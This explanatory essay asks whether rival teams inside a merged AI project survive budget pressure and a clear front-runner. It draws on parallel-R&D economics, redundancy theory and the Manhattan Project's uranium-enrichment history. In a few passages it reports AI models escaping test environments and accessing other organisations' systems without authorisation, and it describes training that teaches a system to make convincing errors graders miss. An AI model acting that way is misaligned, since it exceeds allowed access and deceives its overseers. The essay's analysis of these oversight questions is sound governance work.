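# Do rival teams inside a single merged AI project survive budget pressure, races and agreement at the top?

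## What parallel teams in a merged project are, and what it means for one to survive

Parallel teams are teams within one project that pursue the same goal at the same time by different technical methods. Managers of large research programmes set them up when nobody knows which method will work. The wartime atomic bomb project, for example, tried several ways of enriching uranium. Some proposals for governing advanced AI would merge the leading developers into a single project but keep rival teams inside it, so that one team's mistake does not spread to the whole project. This protection lasts only as long as the rival teams do, and the people who run a project often have good reasons to end them.

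Suppose a merged AI project has two teams, each training its own system by its own method on half of the project's computing chips. After a year, Team A's system is clearly better. Its leader tells the director, who controls the chips, that with all of them Team A could finish its next version in six months instead of twelve. Team B's leader answers that Team B's system works differently, and that nobody has shown that Team A's system is free of faults the tests would miss. The director must decide whether Team B keeps its half of the chips.

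The director runs a *consolidated project*: one organisation, under one final authority and one budget, that has taken over work which several organisations used to do or could have done. The single authority matters most. Competing companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic are not parallel teams, however similar their work, because neither can take the other's chips away. A *route* is a technical approach to the project's goal, such as one way of training an AI system. The *front-runner* is the route or team that decision-makers believe, rightly or wrongly, is most likely to succeed first or best. Any other parallel team is a *second team*, even if there are three or four of them. *Down-selection* is the decision to stop funding some routes and continue with fewer, usually one. The *scarce input* is the resource that most limits progress, which is chips in this example but may be money, skilled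 people or test slots in other projects.

The usual argument for paying for a second team is that systems built the same way may share a hidden fault. If Team A's method rewards a system for answers that look right to human graders, the system may learn to make convincing errors. Later versions trained the same way can pick up the same habit, and graders who missed it once will probably miss it again. Comparing these systems with each other will not help, because their answers will match. A system built another way may give different answers, which at least shows engineers where to look. A second team therefore has *checking value*, because it can find faults in a front-runner that appears to work, and *hedging value*, because the front-runner may fail or be late.

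Separate management does not guarantee this kind of difference. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that by the end of September 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all disclosed incidents in which their models got out of test environments. Anthropic alone had reported four cases of its Claude models entering other organisations' systems without authorisation. These companies have different owners and compete hard, but they train large models in broadly similar ways and had similar incidents. The incidents may have had unrelated causes, so they are weak evidence of a common fault. They are still a reason to ask how a second team's route differs, rather than assume it does because the team has a different manager.

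### Five outcomes for a second team

A second team rarely just lives or dies. Five outcomes are worth telling apart, and each has a simple test.

| Outcome | Test |
|---|---|
| Continues in full | The team has its own leader and its own route, and its present resources are enough to finish. |
| Shrinks to a backup | The team has its own leader and route, but could finish only if the director gave it more. |
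| Combines with the front-runner | The team's people and designs go into the front-runner's system, under the front-runner's leader. |
| Exists in name only | The team still has a title and a leader, but nobody in it is working on a separate route. |
| Closes | The team has no staff and no budget, and nobody else has taken up its route. |

A team *survives* only if it fits the top row, which means it keeps its own leadership, its own route and enough resources to finish. This standard is demanding because under a looser one, a director could halve a team every year and the team would still count as surviving.

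To illustrate the tests, suppose that finishing a system takes at least 30% of the project's chips for a year. If the director cuts Team B's share from 50% to 35%, the team works more slowly but continues in full. At 5%, it can run small experiments and keep its engineers in practice, which makes it a backup. It could resume full work if Team A failed, provided its engineers had stayed and there was still a year to spare.

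The director might instead move Team B's engineers into Team A and ask them to bring their best ideas along. Both leaders may sincerely describe this as getting the best of both systems, and the resulting system may well be better than either. It is nonetheless one system, and if it has a hidden fault the project has nothing to compare it with. (If the engineers scatter to whatever jobs are open and their designs go in a drawer, the team has closed.)

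A team that exists in name only is the hardest to spot from outside. Team B could become one even if it kept its leader and its full 50% share. Suppose that, under pressure to catch up, it drops its own half-trained system and starts from a copy of Team A's. It has then probably inherited whatever is wrong with Team A's system, and an auditor who counted only chips and salaries would wrongly report that Team B had survived as a rival.

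Whether a team has survived also depends on when one looks. The two most important dates are the day the director settles on a front-runner and the day the front-runner's system goes into use. A second team that closes between those dates has given the project some protection against delay, but nobody is left working on the other approach to check the finished system once people rely on it.

### What pushes a director to choose

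Four pressures affect the decision. The first is a clear front-runner. Once everybody can see that Team A is ahead, each chip Team B uses seems to delay Team A. The second is a tight budget, when the project cannot afford to finish two systems even if its leaders want to. The third is a deadline or a rival state. Its effect is harder to predict, because a hurried director might put everything into the best route or might decide that relying on a single route is too risky. The fourth is agreement among the leaders. If everyone with a vote favours Team A, Team B needs an *outside sponsor*, a body that the project's leaders don't control and that wants Team B to continue, such as a legislature or a military customer.

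Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, examined the effects of merging the western developers in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can do.) Competing projects have reasons to scrutinise each other's systems, so a merger leaves fewer people with both the skill and the incentive to expose malpractice. A single project could have checks and balances built into its design, but Forethought points out that its leaders could more easily abandon them, because they would be a matter of policy rather than competitive survival. A second team is one such check. In a market, Team B could continue for as long as it found investors or customers, but inside the merged project it needs the director's continued agreement, unless someone has limited the director's power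 to close it.

One attraction of a merger is that developers would stop racing each other, but in the same research note Forethought expects that some racing could continue between teams within the project. This makes parallel teams harder to defend, because a director who closes Team B can claim to be acting for safety. Forethought tentatively thinks centralising would probably do net harm, mainly because it concentrates power, though its researchers call the question very unclear and the note rough.

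### Where consolidation stands in December 2026

There is no merged AI project in the United States, and neither the White House nor the leading developers have announced a plan for one. On December 3, 2026, federal officials met representatives of SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Everything they agreed to applies to each company separately. Each is to form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by December 31, and each aims to have a committee of its board review its compliance by January 31, 2027.

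They also raise money separately, on a scale that would make a merger expensive. In late September, Anthropic's leaked prospectus set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, while OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Anthropic went public in November, so anyone who wanted to put the two companies under one budget would now also have to deal with its public shareholders.

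The December dates put into practice the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of six companies signed on September 29. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general.) The accord has four layers: internal controls on each company's models, an internal team to check the controls, an external auditor, and an independent committee of the board. It is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, as Mascellino noted, although Trump called it morally binding. All four layers are ways of inspecting a system a company has already chosen to build, and none involves building a second system by another route. A merged project could therefore adopt the whole accord and still have only one team.

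The Super Intelligence Force is a task force of officials whose job is to coordinate federal policy on AI. Trump announced it on October 4 and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. Its other members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office, and it reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). No act of Congress gives it powers of its own, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*. It commissioned a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers at its first official meeting, on October 15. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, lists the report's three subjects as cybersecurity and critical infrastructure,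 biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". The task force has 120 days, until about the middle of February 2027, to do its work. It could recommend something more drastic, but at present it has no power over how any company divides its chips.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are exploring a self-regulatory body modeled on the one that oversees American brokers and investment firms, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). They hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The three companies would remain separate developers with their own budgets. Even this cooperation has raised antitrust concerns, according to Yildirim's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join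 Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (2026), and a full merger would presumably raise stronger ones.

Officials have compared the Genesis Mission, a federal programme that began in November 2025 and applies AI to scientific research, to the wartime bomb project. The resemblance lies mostly in ambition, since the Genesis Mission spreads money over many laboratories and goals. In July 2026 the Department of Energy chose 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications, and 342 institutions are taking part, with universities leading about 60% of the projects, according to the Chinese technology site Huxiu in *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026). Managers do down-select, dropping projects on a short cycle much as venture capitalists do, and Huxiu reports that some scientists fear this will hurt long-term basic research.

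Proposals for public ownership come closer to a merger, but most still fall well short of one. In June 2026 Trump said that the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) also describes a proposed "Public Wealth Fund", to which OpenAI would donate shares, and adds that Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to go further. In July OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was reportedly suggesting that all the leading AI companies give 5% of their equity to US sovereign funds (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, citing the Financial Times). Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a stake at that point, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026). A shareholder with 5% of each company would collect dividends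 but could not close a team at any of them.

Full nationalisation has advocates too. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, likens AI to a weapon of mass destruction and argues that a few very rich owners should not control it. Adam Thierer had argued against government control in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which says that every major technological revolution eventually produces such calls. Nationalisation would not necessarily produce a consolidated project. A government could own several laboratories and give each its own budget and protected mission, or it could put one official over all of them.

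The government also doesn't need to own a company to control what it releases. In June 2026 the administration applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and forced the company to withdraw them from public access, according to the Center for American Progress, a think tank that called the step unprecedented. The director in the example can also take one team's chips and give them to its rival, a power nobody in Washington has yet claimed over the leading developers.

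## When a second team is worth its cost

Economists at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, studied a version of the director's problem in the 1950s. The Air Force usually had several promising designs for a new aircraft or missile, and its planners tried to specify the whole system before development began. RAND's economists thought this often cost more than it saved. Defenders of parallel teams still tend to start from their work, although it supports the case for starting several approaches much better than the case for keeping them going.

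### Why it pays to start several routes

Early estimates of how a design will turn out are often wrong. Klein (1962), in *The Decision Making Problem in Development*, found that only one of the fighter aircraft he studied kept the technology and role its planners had intended. To deal with unreliable estimates, Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, proposed starting several designs at once and then "cutting down the list of competing projects as estimates improve". He used the wartime bomb project as his example. He thought the approach made most sense when the advance was large, nobody could tell which design was best, and prototypes were cheap compared with the finished system. Lenfle (2011), in *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty*, adds a condition from Nelson's memo, that there is too little time to try the alternatives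 one after another.

*Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) works through a numerical example that Nelson published in 1961. The Air Force wants a new fighter. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months to build and test. The test has a 40% chance of revealing a good design, which takes another $50 million and 20 months to finish. Otherwise the design is poor, and finishing it takes $100 million and 50 months. The Air Force finishes only one aircraft and picks a good design if it has one.

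With a single prototype, the expected cost is $90 million and the expected time is 58 months. A second prototype adds $10 million, but it cuts the chance of being stuck with a poor design from 60% to 36%, which saves $12 million on average. Two prototypes are therefore cheaper and faster than one. The table extends the calculation to five prototypes, and its last column adds $1 million for each month the Air Force has to wait.

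| Prototypes | Chance that all are poor | Expected cost | Expected time | Cost including delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | $90.0m | 58.0 months | $148.0m |
| 2 | 36% | $88.0m | 50.8 months | $138.8m |
| 3 | 22% | $90.8m | 46.5 months | $137.3m |
| 4 | 13% | $96.5m | 43.9 months | $140.4m |
| 5 | 8% | $103.9m | 42.3 months | $146.2m |

Three prototypes are best if delay costs $1 million a month. Each extra prototype adds less than the one before, because it helps only when all the others are poor, and that becomes less likely as more are added. Lenfle, citing Hitch and McKean's *The Economics of Defense in the Nuclear Age* (1960), reports a similar conclusion from RAND's wider research, that the benefit of another route falls quickly beyond three or four.

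That figure applies only to a handful of serious contenders. A project needs many more attempts when each one is unlikely to succeed. In one of Scherer's examples, each attempt has a 5% chance of success and the sponsor wants a 95% chance that at least one works. The cheapest plan starts with six attempts and, if none succeeds, reaches a total of 60 over six rounds.

Scherer points out that Nelson also left out an obvious alternative. The Air Force could build one prototype, drop it if it is poor, and try another. With up to three attempts in sequence, the expected cost falls to $80.4 million, less than for any number of parallel prototypes, but the expected time rises to 65.7 months. Compared with two prototypes side by side, the sequence saves $7.6 million and takes about 15 months longer. The saving justifies the delay only if each extra month costs less than about $500,000.

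Loch, Terwiesch and Thomke (2001), in *Parallel and Sequential Testing of Design Alternatives*, analysed this trade-off more generally. Expensive tests favour trying one design at a time, because an early success saves the cost of the rest. Slow tests and costly delays favour trying several together. Suppose there are two equally likely candidates and one of them is right. Testing both at once takes two tests and one round of waiting. Testing them in turn takes, on average, one and a half of each. Running both together is therefore cheaper whenever a round of waiting costs more than a test. If a training run costs $1 billion and lasts a year, two at once make sense only if losing a year would cost the project more than $1 billion. (The published paper also finds that unreliable tests make parallel testing less attractive. A 1999 draft had concluded the opposite, so I would not lean on that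 result.)

Nelson's condition about cheap prototypes is hard to meet in AI. Small training experiments are cheap, but some faults may appear only in large systems. Team B may have spent most of the cost of a finished system by the time it has one large enough to compare with Team A's.

Under these models, the director has little reason to keep Team B once the results are in. In the fighter example, work stops on all but one prototype the day the tests end, which makes the approach affordable. Finishing two good designs would cost $120 million. RAND's summary of *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* allows that a buyer may sometimes do well to develop several systems completely, to compare their performance and production costs before ordering one. But the usual advice is to start several, learn quickly and drop the weaker ones.

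### A rule for keeping or cutting

Real tests rarely settle things as cleanly as Nelson's do. At each review the director has to judge whether enough doubt remains about Team A to justify paying for Team B. Let *p* be the chance that Team A succeeds, *q* the chance that Team B succeeds if Team A fails, and *V* the value of success. Team B makes a difference only when Team A fails and Team B doesn't, so the director should keep it if

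(1 − *p*) × *q* × *V* > the cost of keeping it.

The left-hand side is Team B's hedging value. Suppose success is worth $10 billion and Team B costs $1 billion to keep.

| Team A's chance (*p*) | Team B's chance if A fails (*q*) | Hedging value | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.6 | $2.4 billion | Keep |
| 0.83 | 0.6 | about $1 billion | Break-even |
| 0.95 | 0.6 | $0.3 billion | Cut |
| 0.60 | 0.2 | $0.8 billion | Cut |

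Team B is equally good in the first three rows, and it goes from a bargain to a waste of money only because Team A's prospects improve. In the last row, Team A is no more likely to succeed than in the first, but Team B is a poor hedge because the two routes tend to fail together.

The cost in this rule is only what the project has yet to spend on the second team. If Team B needs just $200 million more to finish, it is worth keeping until *p* reaches about 0.97. A second team that is nearly done is therefore much easier to justify than one that has barely started.

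Sometimes closing Team B would free its chips for Team A rather than save money. Keeping Team B then delays Team A, by six months in the example of the two leaders and their director. If each month is worth $200 million, keeping Team B costs $1.2 billion, and the break-even point is *p* = 0.8. If the project is in more of a hurry and each month is worth $500 million, the cost is $3 billion, and the director should close Team B on financial grounds even though Team A has a 40% chance of failing.

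The rule also depends on guesses, and the people with the best information about *p* usually work for Team A. If they persuade the director that *p* is 0.9 when it is really 0.7, Team B will seem to be worth $0.6 billion instead of $1.8 billion. In *Parallel Strategies in Development Projects*, Abernathy and Rosenbloom (1969) studied real projects and simulated the manager's decision. They concluded that managers could feasibly collect the economic data they needed and that ignoring it was costly. But a forecast of whether a new kind of AI system will work is probably harder to check than a development budget.

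It is easy to overstate *q*, the chance that Team B succeeds if Team A has failed, by using Team B's overall chance of success instead. Team A may have failed because the task is harder than anyone thought. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a shared problem, such as bad data that both teams use, defeats every route. Otherwise, each route has a 30% chance of failing for reasons of its own. Team B then has a 63% chance of success overall, but only 51% if Team A has failed.

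Extra teams cannot remove the shared problem. In this example, the chance that every team fails is 37% with one team, 18% with two and 12% with three, and it never drops below 10% however many are added. NASA's *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy* likewise says that in engineering, no number of backups can reduce the risk of failure below the risk from a cause they share. Scherer warns that an organisation running several trials may favour the same broad technical approaches in all of them. This is a particular worry for a merged project because one director hires both leaders and may approve both plans.

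### Checking a front-runner that seems to work

Abernathy and Rosenbloom, quoted by Lenfle, defined a parallel strategy as pursuing several approaches when success with any one would be enough. On that definition, a second success is surplus. Treating it as surplus is reasonable when success is easy to recognise. Flight tests can show whether a fighter meets its specification, and the Air Force has little use for a second aircraft that does the same job. Treating it as surplus is less reasonable for an AI system that might pass every test and still have a serious fault.

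Suppose that Team A's system has passed all its tests, so *p* is practically 1 and Team B has no hedging value left. There is still a 5% chance that the system has a hidden fault which would cause $200 billion of damage. If Team B would catch that fault half the time, early enough to prevent the damage, its checking value is

0.05 × 0.5 × $200 billion = $5 billion.

That is five times the cost of keeping Team B. The team is worth keeping if its hedging value and checking value together exceed its cost.

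These numbers are illustrative, and the result is sensitive to them. Team B only just pays for itself if the chance of a hidden fault is 1% instead of 5%, or if the chance is 5% but Team B would catch the fault only one time in ten. Its value also shouldn't include faults that somebody else would find anyway. If outside auditors would catch 60% of the faults and Team B would catch half of the rest, its checking value falls from $5 billion to $2 billion. That is still twice its cost, but it depends on Team B finding faults that good auditors miss, which is unlikely if its system closely resembles Team A's.

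As Team A nears success, Team B becomes less valuable as a hedge, so a director who considers only that value will tend to close Team B just before its checks would be most useful.

Budget reviews tend to leave out the value of checking. Team B's cost appears in this year's accounts, but its benefit is a disaster that doesn't happen, which nobody can record there. Much of the $200 billion loss would fall on people outside the project, so it may never count against the project's budget. Team A can also show reviewers a long list of tests its system has passed, while Team B's leader has to argue that there may be a fault those tests cannot detect. Team B would get money much more easily if it had already found such a fault. A reviewer can follow the evidence honestly and still put the value of further checking at zero.

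People have also long treated duplication as waste. Access Magazine's *Redundancy the lesson from the Loma Prieta earthquake* describes this habit in transport planning, where the standard practice is to build just enough capacity for expected traffic. After the 1989 earthquake, spare routes protected the San Francisco Bay Area from much worse disruption, but planners had not built them as insurance. Santa Cruz, which had fewer alternative routes, suffered more.

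### Redundancy in government, and how it can backfire

The political scientist Martin Landau attacked this habit in a 1969 article, *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap*. He opened with a flight on which the rudder malfunctioned. The pilot landed safely by using other features of the aircraft to compensate, and later told Landau that all planes had such safety factors built in. Landau thought government agencies needed similar safety factors. In a passage quoted in Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021), he argued that an organisation with only the "absolutely minimal number of parts" could not detect its own errors. He also thought that managers who settled on a solution too early, for the sake of economy and control, were acting as if they knew things they did not.

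This argument is close to the one for checking value. Jonathan Bendor, another political scientist, developed it in *Parallel Systems* (1985), a study of duplication in American public transport. He argued that duplicate agencies can improve reliability without being completely independent, as long as they don't always fail together. Rivals also give politicians a second source of information, so they don't have to rely on what one agency tells them about its own plans. A director who hears only from Team A is in much the same position as a legislature with only one agency to ask.

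Unlike mechanical parts, people change their behaviour when they know they have a backup. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Sagan (2004) examined proposals made after the September 11 attacks to post more guards at American nuclear sites, and warned that extra guards could make the sites less secure. His three main worries were shared or newly introduced faults, shirking, and overcompensation, in which people take more risks because they feel protected.

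A safeguard can itself be dangerous. Institutional Investor's *Fail safe operations failing to be safe* gives two of Sagan's examples: an extra aircraft engine is one more engine that might explode, and an extra guard is one more person who might be an infiltrator. Team B's system is also one more system that might do harm. If it had a 2.5% chance of causing a $200 billion disaster, the expected loss would cancel the entire $5 billion value of checking. This risk exists even if the project never releases the system, since models have already got out of test environments.

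Overcompensation could do as much damage. Suppose Team A tests its system less carefully because it expects Team B to find any mistakes, and the chance of a hidden fault rises from 5% to 10%. Team B still catches half of the faults, so the chance that one gets through is 5%, the same as with a careful Team A and no Team B. The project would have spent $1 billion on Team B without reducing that risk.

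Shirking is a weaker objection to a second team than it first appears. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, describes Sagan's model, in which a lone guard is 75% effective and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, because each relies on the others. With six guards, each one's effectiveness falls to zero. But if one alert guard is enough to stop an attack, and the guards succeed or fail independently, two of them stop 84% of attacks, compared with 75% for one. Adding a second guard helps as long as each guard's effectiveness falls by less than 25 points. Even on Sagan's pessimistic assumption, the share of attacks stopped doesn't fall until a third guard is added, which lowers it to 83%.

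Bunn showed that the collapse at six guards depends heavily on how the model treats shirking. If each new guard instead reduces everyone's effectiveness by 15% of its current level, the group does considerably better than in Sagan's version and never collapses. If the reduction is 5%, the group soon becomes almost completely effective. Bunn also thought that adding guards might sometimes improve performance, since guards who expect to lose a fight may run away. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system and found support for two of Sagan's three hypotheses, including the one about shared faults. A simulation can show that a mechanism is possible, but not how strong it is in a real organisation.

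No public data existed on how strongly guards affected one another, so Bunn recommended collecting some from the mock attacks that nuclear sites already staged. A merged AI project could run a similar exercise. Someone outside both teams could plant known faults in copies of Team A's system and count those that Team B finds but Team A and the auditors miss. The director could then replace the assumed one-half with a measured figure, and Team B's leader could present the results at a budget review.

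## What happened to the rival methods of enriching uranium

The wartime atomic bomb project, which Nelson used as his example, ran several methods of enriching uranium at once under a single authority. Some of those methods competed for decades, so their history helps test whether a front-runner causes its rivals to be shut down. During the war, the lead changed too often for that to happen to all the others. Most of the closures came after the war, when one method was working well. But the project had cancelled the method that dominates today in 1942.

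Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope (form of the element) that a uranium bomb needs. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Enrichment means raising the share of uranium-235, to more than 90% for an efficient weapon. The two isotopes behave alike in chemical reactions, so engineers have to separate them physically, and most methods rely on uranium-238 being slightly heavier.

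In *electromagnetic separation*, a magnet bends a beam of charged uranium atoms. The lighter atoms curve more sharply, so the two isotopes land in different collectors. In *gaseous diffusion*, pumps push a uranium gas through a barrier full of microscopic holes. The lighter molecules get through slightly more easily, and after hundreds of barriers the gas is much richer in uranium-235. A *gas centrifuge* spins the gas rapidly in a cylinder, which throws the heavier molecules outward and leaves lighter gas near the centre. *Liquid thermal diffusion* puts a liquid uranium compound in the gap between two tall pipes, one inside the other. One wall is hot and the other cold, and the lighter isotope gathers near the hot wall and rises. The project could also bypass enrichment by making plutonium, another bomb material, from uranium-238 in a nuclear reactor.

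Opinion about the best enrichment method changed repeatedly:

| Date | Front-runner | Who favoured it |
|---|---|---|
| 1940 | Gas centrifuge | Many American scientists |
| July 1941 | Gaseous diffusion | A British government committee |
| Autumn 1942 | Electromagnetic separation | The bomb project's scientific committee |
| December 1942 | Gaseous diffusion | A review panel made up mostly of industrial engineers |
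| 1943–44 | Electromagnetic separation | The project's director |
| 1946 | Gaseous diffusion | The Army |
| 1985 | Laser separation | The US Department of Energy |
| Today | Gas centrifuge | Most producers of enriched uranium |

Early rankings of the methods were a poor guide to which would succeed. In 1940 a single electromagnetic machine would have needed 27,000 years to separate one gram of uranium-235, according to Gosling's *The Manhattan Project* (2010), an official history. The British committee dismissed the electromagnetic method in 1941, along with plutonium, and recommended gaseous diffusion alone. In 1942 the electromagnetic method was in the lead. The uranium in the Hiroshima bomb went through an electromagnetic plant and the Nagasaki bomb used plutonium, so the Americans would have closed the routes that produced both bombs if they had followed the British advice.

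### Keeping every method in 1942

Vannevar Bush, who ran the US government's wartime research office, told the president in *Bush's Letter to Roosevelt* that the most promising methods could be picked "by next summer". The centrifuge was well ahead in contract funding at that stage. The contracts listed with the letter include $112,000 for centrifuge work and $50,000 for designing a gaseous diffusion pilot plant.

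James Conant, the president of Harvard, chaired the committee of scientists that advised Bush on the bomb. In a memorandum to Bush, quoted by Lenfle, he warned that discarding some of the methods might mean "betting on the slower horse unconsciously". He thought all of them looked equally promising but would probably not take equally long. Unforeseen delays could easily separate them by six months or a year, and nobody could tell in advance which method would suffer them. With four such methods, a director who chose one would have had a one-in-four chance of choosing the fastest. (Lenfle dates the memorandum May 14, 1942 in one passage and April 14 in another. May fits better with the meeting that followed.)

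On May 23 the committee recommended taking four methods to the pilot-plant stage and planning full production for each. Three enriched uranium, by centrifuge, gaseous diffusion and electromagnetic separation, and the fourth produced plutonium. According to Gosling, the committee chose all four because it could not identify a clear front-runner.

Conant also kept all the teams going because, Hershberg reports in *Conant & the Bomb*, he worried about "disheartened and discontented people" taking their complaints to the country's leading physicists or to the public. That would have been disastrous for a secret project. His main argument was still that Germany might be working on a bomb too. But a second team can evidently survive for a while, whatever its technical merits, because closing it would cause trouble.

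Roosevelt approved the plan on June 17. According to Hershberg, the president's one key question was whether Bush had the money, and Bush assured him that he did. The decision is weak evidence of any one person's foresight. In the Nuclear Museum's *James B. Conant's Interview*, recorded in 1965, Conant said that he remembered nothing about the meeting and that the recommendation was the committee's, not his. He added that the committee recommended an all-out programme on the condition that the bomb was urgent enough to justify one, which only the president could judge.

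### The cuts of November 1942

In September 1942 the Army put General Leslie Groves in charge of the project. He wanted to know by the end of the year which methods would produce a bomb soonest. In late October Conant told Bush that the centrifuge was the "weakest horse". On November 12 the Military Policy Committee, a small board that oversaw Groves, cancelled work on the centrifuge. The scientific committee agreed two days later.

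The technical case against the centrifuge was strong. The model that Westinghouse was building shook so badly that its parts kept failing, and even a reliable design would have had to be built in the tens of thousands to produce a useful amount of uranium-235. But gaseous diffusion was hardly in better shape. The Columbia University team working on it had not yet produced any uranium-235, and nobody knew whether a suitable barrier would be ready before the war ended. The centrifuge may have suffered from being easier to test, since people had seen its model fail while the case for gaseous diffusion still rested largely on theory.

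The project came close to a much deeper cut when the scientific committee "toyed with", in Gosling's words, funding only the electromagnetic method, because Ernest Lawrence, the Berkeley physicist who led that work, had made so much progress. Conant talked the committee out of it. Later in November Groves asked Warren Lewis, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to review the remaining methods with three representatives of the chemical company DuPont. Lewis's panel moved gaseous diffusion to first place and recommended only a small electromagnetic plant, because it doubted that Lawrence could produce enough uranium-235 to matter in the war.

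Two competent groups had therefore favoured different methods after looking at much the same evidence within weeks of each other. Conant also disagreed with the panel, because a gaseous diffusion plant could not produce any enriched uranium until the entire plant was running, while Lawrence's machines could start delivering sooner and perhaps make a bomb possible in 1944. He and the panel compromised, and on December 28 Roosevelt approved full-scale plants for gaseous diffusion and plutonium, as well as an electromagnetic plant.

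Work on the centrifuge continued after the vote to cancel it. Hershberg describes a long and bitter struggle in which its supporters repeatedly tried to revive it. The Army dropped its support in January 1944, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Isotope Separation Methods* (2014). That may be when the research funding ended, since the plans for a plant had been dropped more than a year earlier. Either way, the centrifuge team stopped being a serious contender in November 1942.

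The electromagnetic route narrowed in a similar way. Scientists began with three devices: Lawrence's calutron, an "ionic centrifuge" (unrelated to the gas centrifuge) and Princeton's isotron. Within a few months most of the effort went into the calutron. The Princeton work continued until February 1943, when most of the group moved to other jobs, according to Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Electromagnetic Separation Of Uranium Isotopes*. The ionic centrifuge survived on a small scale at Westinghouse until the winter of 1944–45. By the tests in the first section, the isotron team closed and the ionic centrifuge at best shrank to a backup. Outsiders who counted the electromagnetic method as a single surviving route would have missed both losses.

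### How rivals became stages in a chain

In July 1943 Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory designing the bomb at Los Alamos, warned that the bomb would need three times as much material as expected. Groves responded by doubling the planned size of Y-12, the electromagnetic plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Late that summer the project also decided that K-25, the gaseous diffusion plant, would now enrich uranium only to about 50%, and Y-12 would do the rest. This let the builders leave out the most troublesome upper part of K-25.

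Groves kept building K-25 even though it had no workable barrier. Gosling says this was because the project had already spent a great deal on it and it might still succeed. Only the second was a good reason to continue, as Y-12's problems soon showed. Y-12's first set of machines started in the autumn of 1943 with leaking tanks, failed welds and short-circuiting magnets. On December 15 Groves shut it down and had the magnet coils sent back to the manufacturer. By the end of February 1944 a second set had made about 200 grams of uranium at only 12% enrichment. The first four sets did not run together until April, four months late.

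By then both surviving enrichment methods were in trouble, and help came from another method, liquid thermal diffusion, which the government's uranium committee had considered in 1940 and decided was not worth pursuing. Its inventor, Philip Abelson, moved to the Naval Research Laboratory in 1941, where he found more support. In 1942 he had few positive results and lost all contact with the main project's scientific committee, according to *More Uranium Research*, a government history. Roosevelt had told Bush's people to keep the Navy out of the bomb project, but the Navy wanted nuclear power for submarines and had its own budget. In January 1944 it started building a 100-column plant in Philadelphia.

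In late April 1944, Oppenheimer wrote to Groves about Abelson's plant and suggested using thermal diffusion to enrich uranium slightly before feeding it into Y-12. Groves approved a plant at Oak Ridge, called S-50, in late June, according to the Nuclear Museum's *S-50 Plant*. It had 2,142 columns, each 48 feet high and closely copied from the Navy's. K-25's nearly finished power station could supply the steam. Groves gave the builders 90 days from September 27 to get the plant running, but not all the columns were running until March 1945.

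An electromagnetic machine handles a roughly fixed amount of uranium a day, so the uranium-235 it collects rises roughly in proportion to the share in its feed. If another plant raises that share from 0.7% to 0.9%, the same machine collects over a quarter more. Thermal diffusion could therefore make Y-12 more productive, even though it would have been a hopeless way to make bomb material on its own.

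The project's earlier reviewers had mostly missed this. When they studied Abelson's work in early 1943, they recommended expanding it but concluded that it should not replace gaseous diffusion. That advice was sensible, but it left open whether a method too weak to replace a stronger one could still help it. Oppenheimer asked that question more than a year later.

By February 1945 the production committee expected that feeding uranium through S-50, then K-25, then Y-12 would work best, and K-25's performance in April confirmed this. Atomic Archive's *Progress at Oak Ridge* credits Groves's deputy, Kenneth Nichols, with coordinating a complicated feed schedule to get the most from all three plants.

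Lenfle argues that economists since Nelson have missed the importance of this episode by treating parallel development as a set of alternatives, fixed at the start, from which a manager eventually picks one. Groves and Oppenheimer could also move people and money between methods without closing any, combine competing methods, or add one that the project had rejected. A director deciding what to do with a second team therefore has more options than keeping or cutting it.

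Lenfle's account needs two corrections, though. Groves decided in late summer 1943 that K-25 would feed Y-12, but Lenfle describes the project as a pure competition until the crisis of mid-1944. The crisis added a third plant, S-50, and a better order for using the plants. According to the Department of Energy, S-50, which used thermal diffusion, sped up deliveries of weapons-grade uranium by only about a week. That is hard to reconcile with Lenfle's claim that combining the methods "very probably saved the uranium path to the bomb". If combining them did save the uranium bomb, it was mostly because of K-25.

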